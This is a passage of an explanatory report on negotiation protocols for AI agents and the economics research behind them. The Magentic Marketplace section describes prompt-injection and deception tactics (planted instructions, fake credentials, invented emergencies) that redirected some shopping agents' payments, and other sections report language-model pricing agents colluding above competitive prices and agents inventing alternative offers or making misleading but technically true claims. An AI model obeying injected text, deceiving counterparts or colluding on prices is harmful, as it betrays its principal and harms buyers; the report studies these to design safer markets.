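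*Preference elicitation* reduces the work further by asking only about values that could affect the outcome. If a mediator knows that slow delivery saves the supplier $30, it only needs to ask the shop whether fast delivery is worth $30 more to it. The shop says no, because the difference is $5. That one-bit answer is enough to choose slow delivery without revealing the $100 or the $95. The supplier can ask the same question without a mediator by offering slow delivery for $75 and fast for $105.

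Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal proved that when bidders may have any preferences over combinations, finding the best allocation can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods, however well the questions are chosen. Neither a bidding language nor a mediator's questions will uncover an issue that nobody has defined.

### When cheap talk is believable

Talk can uncover such issues, but agents need a reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company choosing between two jobs for a new employee, Sally. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim. When interests partly agree, vague statements can be credible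 even when precise ones aren't.

A supplier has more reason to believe a shop that says "Next week is fine" than one that says "I can't go above $70." A shop that lies about delivery may get the wrong delivery, whereas every shop would like its supplier to believe it can't pay more. These two kinds of statement are hard to separate completely. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2014) models a buyer who describes its tastes before the seller makes a final offer. A fuller description gets the buyer a better-fitting product but also a higher price, so the buyer does best by staying vague.

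Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that talking before the seller posts a price for a single good can't make either party better off. The result changes when the deal has a second dimension. In one example, a dealer has one car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. The buyer doesn't know the colour yet. Half of buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest are sticklers, who would pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other.

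1. Without talk, a dealer with a red car asks for $46. Every enthusiast buys, and the dealer earns $8 on average. The sticklers who wanted red go without.
2. If the buyer first says "I prefer red", the dealer asks for $40, because everyone who says this will pay at least that much. It earns $10.
3. If the buyer says "I prefer blue", the dealer asks for $46 and sells only to the enthusiasts. It earns $8.

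With talk, the dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2, and every worthwhile sale goes ahead. This result depends on buyers telling the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying, since an enthusiast who lied about the colour would do equally well if red and blue cars are equally common.

The buyer's statement in this example is a single bit, so a schema could include it as a non-binding "preferred colour" field.

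Talk can also matter with only one good if both sides name prices. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) let a buyer and a seller each say whether they are keen to trade before they submit sealed prices. Claiming to be keen leads to a worse price but makes the talks more likely to continue. A buyer with a high limit loses more if the talks end, so it has more reason to admit that it is keen. The talk is therefore partly honest and affects which buyers and sellers trade, but it isn't necessarily efficient. When values are spread evenly, sealed prices alone can already reach Myerson and Satterthwaite's maximum of 84% of the possible gains from trade, and talk can't raise that maximum for agents that lie whenever it benefits them.

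### People who talk beat the bound

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), people who talked before submitting sealed numbers under the midpoint rule exceeded the theoretical limit, especially when they met face to face. In an earlier experiment by Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter, people who met in person captured more than 99% of the possible gains, compared with 92% in an anonymous version.

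Valley and colleagues found that successful pairs used the conversation to settle on a single price that reflected both their values. This avoids the usual failure of the midpoint rule. The seller with a $60 minimum and the buyer with an $80 limit, who miss their trade if they follow the theory, can agree on $70, both submit that price, and trade.

One reason the bargainers don't mislead each other while choosing the price may be that, as Farrell and Rabin think, some people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence, and emphasise that people answer openness with openness. A few honest people can also improve the behaviour of others. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*,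 describe a model in which calculating traders bluff less during the conversation because bluffing could make them miss a profitable trade with somebody who bids honestly.

In 2016, eBay's German site introduced 250-character messages for bargaining. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that people who used the messages were eight percentage points more likely to trade than they would have been without them, and that their breakdown rate fell by 14%. Only about 6% of negotiations by desktop buyers included a message, and people who chose not to write might have gained less. The benefit grew over the first four weeks, as regular sellers' messages became more alike. Buyers, most of whom bargained rarely, showed no such pattern.

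### Would talk help AI agents as much?

There is some reason to expect it to. Language models can agree on a price as easily as people can, and they sometimes volunteer information that a hard bargainer would hide, as Rowan's agent did when it announced its $100 budget. But people seem to benefit from a reluctance to lie and from meeting in person. Agents never meet, and the informed agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested made claims that were mostly misleading but technically true. A principal can instruct an agent to bluff, or train it purely for profit. An honest agent is also easier to exploit than an honest person, because a firm that learns its habits can use them against every copy.

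Language models gain a lot from talk when they have no other way to coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply. Each had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources, and neither got anything if their total requests exceeded the supply. When their goals conflicted most, pairs that could exchange messages achieved 63.2% of the best joint reward, compared with 18.0% for silent pairs. When their goals were fully compatible, talk raised the figure from 56.8% to 87.2%.

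The silent agents couldn't exchange offers either, so this compares talking with not communicating at all. Structured offers would have let them avoid many of the clashes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, supply-chain agents that could send only numeric offers still realised 92.8% of the surplus, but their issues were fixed in advance and they had nothing new to discover.

Pairs that talked also missed much of the available reward. Each model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with all the information, but the pairs reached it in only 33.0% of high-conflict rounds. Yao and colleagues found that agents stuck to early proposals, split resources equally when an unequal split would have earned more, and lost track of what they had agreed. A protocol with numbered offers and exact acceptances would help with the last of these problems.

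### Agents that know what the other side wants

Adding issues and revealing priorities create value only if agents can use the information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. On each turn, an agent wrote two or three sentences and a machine-readable offer. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B. In some negotiations, one or both received an accurate ranking of the other's priorities, along with advice to demand something in return for every concession.

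The table shows averages over 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 means the deal is worth the same to an agent as walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

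When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less certain, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The result was similar with another model, DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

The sellers' written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, and the sellers used this information to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers that gave way didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

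Cosentino and colleagues then structured the agents' reasoning by requiring each agent, before every offer, to name something to concede, something to demand and the resulting exchange. When both agents knew each other's priorities, this template did not bring their deals closer to efficiency, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in price, and the seller then offered accessories to get the old trade-in price back, so two individually reasonable proposals produced no progress.

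Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may bargain better. The agents were also told that making a deal was important, which may have encouraged sellers to concede. Still, these agents had ten issues to negotiate, free text and accurate information, and they made concessions without getting anything in return. So agents given a rich schema won't necessarily find the trades it allows.

The information did help the two sides jointly. When both agents knew each other's priorities, their deals were closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing. A ranking of ten issues as critical, important or flexible takes about 16 bits, slightly less than the price field in the bicycle schema, so agents could exchange such rankings without any prose. But the researchers supplied true rankings, and agents that wrote their own could exaggerate, for example by marking an issue as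 critical to get something in return for conceding it.

### Letting some meaning back in

*Argumentation-based negotiation* lets agents attach reasons to offers and rejections. In the wheel sale, the supplier could reject a low price with the code "delivery speed raises cost" and the figure $30. The shop's agent would learn that delivery speed matters and that waiting could save money. This works best when a binding offer can back up the reason. If the supplier also offers slow delivery for $30 less, the shop doesn't need to believe the supplier's claim about costs.

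Many useful arguments have no such backing. In the example of the picture and the mirror, someone has to write a shared formal language for the agents to describe tools and what they can do. A language model could translate an argument into codes, but only if the list contains the right ones. A longer list also gives agents more ways to lie. Coded reasons therefore suit markets where the same few objections recur, such as late delivery or missing certificates.

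A schema that the parties can extend doesn't have to list every issue in advance. One agent proposes a new issue and its permitted values, and the two negotiate over it if the other agent agrees to add it. But if agents can write the issue's name, they can plant instructions in it, as they could in FIPA's custom fields. A public register of issues avoids this. The supplier would send a number that stands for "delivery time" and choose from the register's list of values, and the shop's software would look up the definition from a source it trusts. The register also reduces the risk that two agents use the same name for different things.

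Extensions still have drawbacks. If the supplier proposes slow delivery, the shop can infer that slow delivery is probably cheaper for the supplier. An agent could also propose dozens of pointless issues to exhaust its counterpart, so the protocol should limit how many each side can add. And a register can't include an issue that nobody has thought of yet.

Agents can cover those issues if they talk freely only to agree on the list, then switch to structured offers. They can still ask the question about next week, but persuasion plays no part in the haggling over price. The first stage should settle only which issues are open, not their terms, because early agreement on easy items can spoil a better package. The agent that makes the offers should receive only the finished list, so that text planted in the conversation can't reach it.

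The opening conversation can still reveal a principal's limit, as it did for the headphone shoppers' agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment. Firms that trade often can avoid much of this risk by having people agree on the list once and letting agents reuse it for many orders. Their schema should then include a rejection code for "a term we need is missing". The second shop's agent could have sent that code when no price worked, to distinguish the missing term from a sale that wasn't worth making.

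## Manipulation that works through offers alone

Even when a schema covers every term the parties need, each agent chooses which prices to offer, when to offer them and how many offers to make. An agent can use those choices to sway its counterpart, but they can also accidentally reveal its principal's limit.

### Opening offers as anchors

In bargaining, an anchor is a number, usually the first one named, that pulls later offers towards it. Suppose the bicycle buyer always opens at $55 and then offers to split the difference. If the seller opens at $95, they meet at $75. If the seller opens at $115, they meet at $85, so the seller gains $10 by naming a price the buyer could never have paid.

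A first offer can anchor a negotiation without any words. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), players bargained over a company's equity by entering percentages in a form. Their first offers predicted both whether they reached a deal and what share the investors got. Players therefore faced a trade-off between a better share and a better chance of agreement.

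Language models respond to anchors too. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a seller's agent that settled at $2,150 for an apartment after opening at $2,550, and at $2,450 after opening at $2,750. Buyers in the anchored negotiations were more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases, although prices were higher. More deliberation helped. Facing the same anchor, the reasoning model o1 paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases. These agents wrote in free text, so their wording may have contributed to these results.

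Buyers can anchor as well. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents trading cameras settled on lower prices when the buyer made the first offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a buyer learned in training to open very low and concede in small steps. In one sale, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. They settled at $30, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

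A protocol can limit anchoring by requiring opening offers to be close to a reference price. If similar bicycles sell for $80 and opening offers must be within 20% of that, the seller can't open above $96. But the rule also stops a seller with a rare model worth $150 from asking for its real value, and it gives whoever chooses the reference price power over every deal.

### What a round price reveals

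Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined 10.5 million eBay listings of collectibles with asking prices from $50 to $550. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than items at nearby prices but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They also received their first offers 6 to 11 days sooner; the average wait was 28 days.

Backus and colleagues concluded that sellers use a round price to signal that they will take less for a quick sale. Consistent with this, sellers with round prices were more likely than others to accept an equally generous offer, and they made lower counter-offers. Buyers can believe the signal because a patient seller wouldn't want to attract low offers.

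Round-priced items might simply be worse, so the researchers compared offers on British listings that eBay also showed to Americans. For an item listed at £100, British buyers saw the round price in the search results, while Americans saw its non-round dollar equivalent. The round price lowered British offers relative to American ones by about £2 at £100 and by £15 to £19 at £500. Americans could see the price in pounds once they opened the listing, so the full effect may be larger.

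An AI agent could send this signal by accident. If it lists a bicycle at $100 because that is a round number, it may attract low offers even though its principal is in no hurry. A marketplace could hide the signal by shifting every asking price by a small random amount, much as the currency conversion did. But sellers who want a quick sale would then lose a way to attract buyers.

### Threats in the last three digits

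In 1996 and 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone frequencies in 493 local markets. Bidding on all of them stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid, and everyone could see who had bid what. In such an auction, two companies that want the same two licences may both do better by each taking one cheaply than by bidding against each other for both. But with so many different licences, they first have to work out who gets which.

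Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that some companies used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which market to leave. US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod also had the leading bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. US West bid $313,378 on Waterloo, and McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets and raised its own bid on Rochester, which McLeod then gave up.

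The FCC's public list of market numbers gave all the bidders a shared code, so they didn't need to arrange one beforehand. Item numbers in an online marketplace could serve the same purpose.

Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three groups of licences, they paid $2.52 per resident covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. But prices weren't noticeably lower in the markets where a threat had succeeded. Cramton and Schwartz suspect the possibility of retaliation discouraged competition elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to prove.

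The FCC later replaced typed bids with a menu, often of nine amounts. A choice among nine amounts carries just over three bits, too few to encode a market number from 1 to 493, which takes almost nine. Bajari and Yeo (2008) report in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that 48.7% of bids exceeded the minimum in an early auction with typed amounts, compared with at most 1.5% in three later auctions with menus.

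Limiting bidders to a menu of bids stops them from using codes, but they can still threaten each other. In the 37 episodes of retaliation that Cramton and Schwartz identified, retaliation succeeded about as often without codes (7 of 14) as with them (12 of 23). The FCC eventually hid bidders' identities too. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, there were 38 episodes of retaliation in an auction that showed identities and 17 in a later one that hid them. Some of the 17 may have been coincidences, since the bidders couldn't be sure whom they were punishing. The two auctions also differed in other ways.

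Both rules have drawbacks. If bicycle prices must be multiples of $5, a seller with an $81 minimum and a buyer with an $84 limit have no price they can agree on. Hiding bidders' identities makes it harder to judge what a licence is worth. Some bidders objected that small companies relied on knowing who their rivals were to reassure lenders about a licence's value.

### How concessions give away a limit

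An agent that concedes predictably can reveal its limit without ever stating it. Suppose the bicycle seller's minimum is $60, and in each round it closes a quarter of the remaining gap between its asking price and that minimum:

| Round | Seller asks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | – |
| 2 | $90.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $82.50 | $7.50 |

The buyer knows neither the $60 nor the quarter, but it can see that the second reduction is three quarters of the first. If the reductions keep shrinking at that rate, they will add up to

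10 / (1 − 0.75) = $40,

so the price is heading for 100 − 40 = $60. More generally, if the first two reductions are *a* and *b*, the estimated minimum is the opening price minus a²/(a − b).

The buyer can now offer $61 and repeat it every round. In round 14 the seller is about to ask for $60.95, so it accepts the $61 and gets $1 of the $40 surplus.

Most agents are less regular than this, but conceding quickly can still lose them money. Among the language models that Bergemann and colleagues tested, buyers that conceded quickly and uniformly did badly because sellers soon learned how much they would pay. Even an opening offer can reveal a lot, so *TERMS-Bench* randomises how harshly its simulated counterpart opens. Otherwise, the agent under test could almost calculate the counterpart's limit from that offer alone.

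Small irregularities make the calculation much less reliable. If the seller rounds $82.50 up to $83, the buyer's estimate becomes $66.67. If it rounds down to $82, the estimate becomes $50. Requiring whole-dollar prices therefore gives some protection with little downside, though a patient buyer can improve its estimate by watching more rounds.

A stricter protocol could keep all offers secret until the buyer's price reaches the seller's. From each failed round, the agents would learn only that their offers hadn't met, not whether they were $2 or $50 apart. They would also learn less about which other terms to trade, and they would have to trust whoever holds the offers.

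### Deadlines, speed and volume

Timing can turn an ordinary offer into an ultimatum. Suppose the bicycle talks have a deadline and the buyer's language model takes five seconds to reply. If the seller waits until six seconds before the deadline to ask for $95, the buyer has time to accept but not to bargain. The protocol can prevent this by giving every offer its own reply period, such as eBay's 48 hours. But with three offers per side, two slow parties could take 12 days to finish. An agent could also stall while its principal looked for a better deal.

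Bidders in a long auction have a different reason to wait, because an early bid shows their rivals what they want. The FCC's activity rule discourages this by reducing the number of licences an inactive company may bid for. It measures licences in bidding units, based on population and bandwidth, and limits a company in the next round to

min(current limit, units it is active on / required share).

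If the required share is 80%, a company with a limit of 100 units that is active on only 40 can bid for at most 40/0.8 = 50 units in the next round. To keep their limits high, some companies bid on licences they didn't want, which is called "parking". The FCC later set minimum opening bids, which made parking riskier because a company could end up paying more for an unwanted licence. But if the minimum is too high, a licence may go unsold.

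Replying quickly can be a big advantage when the counterpart is a language model. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and received structured proposals listing items, quantities and prices. They then paid for the proposal they preferred.

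The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smaller for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal in some conditions. This does no harm if the other proposals are no better, but it means a business may gain more from faster software than from lower prices.

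The order of search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. Search results arrive together but proposals arrive one at a time, so the models' preference for the first proposal seems to come from stopping early.

More options also made the agents choose worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its results. These findings suggest that a seller could profit by burying its rivals' offers under its own, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test a deliberate flood of offers.

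A marketplace can remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a fixed time, shuffling them and delivering them together. Customers would have to wait, which matters when they need something soon, such as lunch. An ordinary program could also sort the offers by price before the model sees them. A cap on offers per seller would reduce flooding, but it would restrict honest sellers with many products, and dishonest ones could get around it by using false names.

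### One open text field is enough

The proposals in Magentic Marketplace were structured, but each business also had a description in ordinary text. Bansal and colleagues used this field to test what they call six manipulation strategies, one of which is an honest description for comparison. The other five were:

- **Fake credentials**, such as a Michelin listing or a James Beard nomination.
- **Fake popularity**, such as a claim to have 50,000 satisfied customers.
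- **Fear of rivals**, with warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **A simple planted instruction**, which told customers' agents to always choose this restaurant first.
- **A planted emergency**, which claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating the rival restaurants.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, although the planted emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, planted instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and popularity also worked on the two small models. Newer models may do better, but a business can still profit by fooling only some agents.

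A marketplace could close this gap by replacing descriptions with coded facts, such as "outdoor seating: yes", and checking important claims itself. Business names would need to be coded too, because a name can also contain an instruction. The agent could see only an identification number, while its principal sees the name. But checking claims costs money, and a restaurant limited to coded facts would find it hard to explain what makes its food special.

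### Collusion without conversation

Sellers that meet repeatedly can keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices. Suppose two shops sell identical bicycles that cost them $60 each, and two buyers a week will each pay up to $100 for one. If both shops charge $100, each sells one bicycle and earns $40 a week. A shop that cuts its price to $99 gets both sales and earns $78 that week. If its rival then cuts its price to $60 permanently, neither shop makes a profit from then on.

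With a weekly discount factor of d, keeping the high price is worth $40/(1 − d). That exceeds the $78 from undercutting if d is above 0.49, so two patient shops can sustain the high price without discussing it. A shop with a factor of 0.4 would value the high price at only $66.67 and do better by undercutting.

Software can learn this behaviour by trial and error. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the highest long-term reward. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts with cuts of their own, which they slowly reversed. But they needed long and costly training, and rivals could easily exploit them, so it wasn't clear whether real firms would use them.

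Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' past prices, but only its own sales and profits. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or that its rival was a computer. If each product costs $1 to make, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about $1.92.

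The agents' prices settled above the competitive level, and their instructions affected how far above. One version reminded them not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged them to explore and said that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes above the single owner's price, and total profits were close to the highest possible. Neither version told the agents to do anything illegal, so a regulator reading the instructions might see nothing wrong.

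Fish and colleagues also found evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When they rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue, its prices rose substantially. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2 and that similar behaviour appears in first-price auctions.

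Collusion may be harder to sustain between agents that differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that unequal patience undermines collusion because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting the other. But a marketplace can't rely on such differences, since many firms may use the same model with similar instructions.

Offers-only protocols don't prevent this kind of collusion, because the prices are the signals. A marketplace can make it harder by hiding sellers' prices from each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of collusion between Q-learning programs depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. Suppose hidden prices and irregular demand make a bicycle shop take two weeks instead of one to notice a rival's price cut. The rival then earns $78 in both weeks, and the discount factor needed to sustain the high price rises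 from 0.49 to 0.70.

Hidden prices also make it harder for new sellers to see where they could undercut existing ones, and for buyers to compare offers. Shops could still get around the rule by sending agents that pose as buyers. The marketplace may also have reasons not to fix such problems. For example, a platform that profits when agents take the first offer has little reason to shuffle the offers. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language-model shopping agents.

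## Language-model agents tested with and without free text

An offers-only protocol still lets agents anchor, threaten and collude through prices, but it blocks written lies and planted instructions. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends partly on what agents lose when they can't write to each other. Several studies have tested language models with and without free text, and their results seem to conflict. Without text, agents made slightly worse deals in a supply-chain experiment, slightly better ones against a scripted counterpart, and almost identical ones when selling a house.

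### What agents lose when neither can write

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had a shop's agent bargain with a supplier's agent over how many units to order and how much to pay for them. Each unit cost the supplier $30 to make and sold in the shop for $60. Average demand was either 80 units or 40, and only the shop knew which. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they failed to agree, both earned nothing.

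If the shop orders q units for a total payment of T, the two gains are

shop: 60 × expected sales − T

supplier: T − 30q.

T cancels out, as the price did in the bicycle sale, so only the quantity affects the total. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above one half. The best order therefore equals average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10 units, the two sides can share about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

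Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. In one version, the agents could attach written messages to their offers. In the other, they could send only numeric offers, acceptances and rejections. Each version had 2,160 negotiations:

| Models | Deals reached, with text | Deals reached, offers only | Surplus realised, with text | Surplus realised, offers only |
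|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| All | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The surplus figures leave out the cost of delay. Agents without text also took slightly longer to agree, at 3.15 rounds instead of 2.98.

Two models account for most of the lost surplus. Without text, GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.6% to 74.7% and Qwen3-32B from 96.1% to 85.7%. The other seven lost less than half a percentage point on average. One possible explanation is that writing a message lets a model calculate before it commits to a price. That would be consistent with GPT-4o-mini's drop, since it doesn't reason before it answers, but Qwen2.5-14B doesn't either, and it did no worse without text.

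Removing free text hardly changed the average split of the surplus, but it changed the split for some models. Suppliers running on the two smaller OpenAI models did worse without text, as the shop's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini. When demand is high, the shift for GPT-5-mini would be worth roughly $200. Suppliers running on the two Gemini models did better without text, as the shop's share fell from 51.4% to 45.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 53.9% to 50.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. The most lopsided results came from Qwen3-Max suppliers, who gave up 91% of the surplus in both versions.

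These splits come from copies of one model bargaining with each other. Liang and Xu paired different companies' models only in the version with text, and there the split depended heavily on which models were paired. So a firm can't use these figures to predict what it would gain or lose by dropping text when bargaining against another company's model.

Text may have mattered so little overall because the offers themselves revealed what only the shop knew about demand. When the shop's agent opened the talks, its first order averaged 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, so a supplier could work out the demand from the quantity alone.

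The format mattered even less when agents bargained over a single price. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so they had $10,000 to share. Each model again played both sides, in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. These were the median prices:

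| Negotiators | With text | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |

The largest difference between formats is $500, or 5% of the surplus. For two of the models, the typical sale price was $225,000 with or without free text, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. With free text, sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Sellers running on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini still revealed it early through their offers when they had no free text.

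Lying made little difference to the price either. When o4-mini could write free text, it invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Removing free text changed its median price by only $300.

Information about the house could affect the price far more than the format did. In one variation with text, the buyer had several similar houses to choose from and no need to hurry. Adding a description of the house and recent local sale prices raised o4-mini's median price from $225,000 to $235,000. This $10,000 increase was twenty times the largest difference between formats, and it went against the buyer despite the buyer's strong position.

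Individual sales can differ even when the medians are identical, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often the talks failed in each format. The prompts may also have pulled prices towards $225,000. In the variations, the buyer's instructions named that figure as its target, and it was also the seller's minimum.

### What agents lose by reading

Both of those experiments removed text from both agents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed it only from the counterpart. The counterpart in their test, TERMS-Bench, is an ordinary program that bargains over a price with a language model. The program has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and an attitude, and uses formulas to decide what to offer and when to accept. In each round it moves its price part of the way toward its limit, with some random noise. GPT-5.2 then puts the program's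 decision into words.

The words can't change the program's prices, so any effect they have must come from how the agent reacts to them. This makes the test good at detecting harm from reading a counterpart's messages. It can't detect any benefit from persuasion, because the program ignores what the agent writes.

The table shows the average share of the surplus that each agent won, counting failed talks as zero:

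| Agent | Counterpart writes | Counterpart silent | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 70.6% | +3.6 | −0.1 to +7.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.8% | 63.0% | +4.2 | +0.6 to +7.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 21.6% | +2.8 | −0.8 to +6.6 |

On the bicycle's $40 surplus, Grok's improvement would be worth $1.68. Across all negotiations, only Grok's interval excludes zero. Among completed deals, Grok and Claude each gained 4.0 points, and both intervals exclude zero. These two models reached deals about as often as before, so the gain came from better prices. The agents also learned very little from reading the messages, since their guesses about the program's limit, urgency and attitude were about as accurate without them.

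Zhang and colleagues used six types of counterpart, four of which form a grid:

| | Tone reflects its attitude | Muted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Follows mainly its own limit and urgency | Candid | Taciturn |
| Reacts more to the agent's moves | Expressive | Strategic |

The other two types are Stochastic, whose prices are noisy, and Adversarial, which bargains hard and writes in a pressuring tone.

An informative tone ought to help an agent, because it gives a clue about how far the counterpart will move. To test this, the researchers calculated what they call the cue penalty:

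average share against Candid and Expressive − average share against Taciturn and Strategic.

All 13 models tested did worse against counterparts with an informative tone. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and for nine of the models it was too large to put down to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and responding badly to a pushy one. Larger models have this weakness too, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and still lost 6.3 points.

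A market price for reference may reduce the penalty. When the researchers replaced their invented prices with real ones from Amazon and told the agents what each product was, the penalty shrank for all eleven models they retested. The median reduction was 4.0 points, almost as large as the median penalty of 4.4 in the original test. The new prices also changed the size of the possible gains, so the reference price may not explain the whole reduction.

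Silencing the counterpart didn't help against every type. Against the Strategic type, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 3.2 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 1.0. Zhang and colleagues argue that Strategic's cues are muted, so its messages are the only useful signal and silence removes them. The evidence for this is thin. Each type had only about 40 silent negotiations, too few to distinguish a 3-point loss from chance, and silence did no harm against the Taciturn type, which also has a muted tone.

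A second experiment used GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini in a wider range of situations. GPT-5 won 55.8% of the surplus when the counterpart sent no text and 52.2% when it did. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with text, at 21.0% instead of 20.1%, so the direction of the effect isn't settled for weak models. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the counterpart's exact limit, it won 96.7% in both formats, so text reduced its share only when it had to estimate the limit. GPT-4o-mini won about 18% even when given the limit, so its main problem was using information in either format.

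### Finding the deal in a conversation

When agents bargain in prose, someone has to work out whether they agreed and on what terms. Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao found in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that this step can distort a comparison between formats.

The main task was to divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B, between two agents. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, the total value is 200 + 200 = 400. If they settle for an equal split of both goods because it sounds fair, each gets 150 and the total is 300, for a score of 75% of the maximum.

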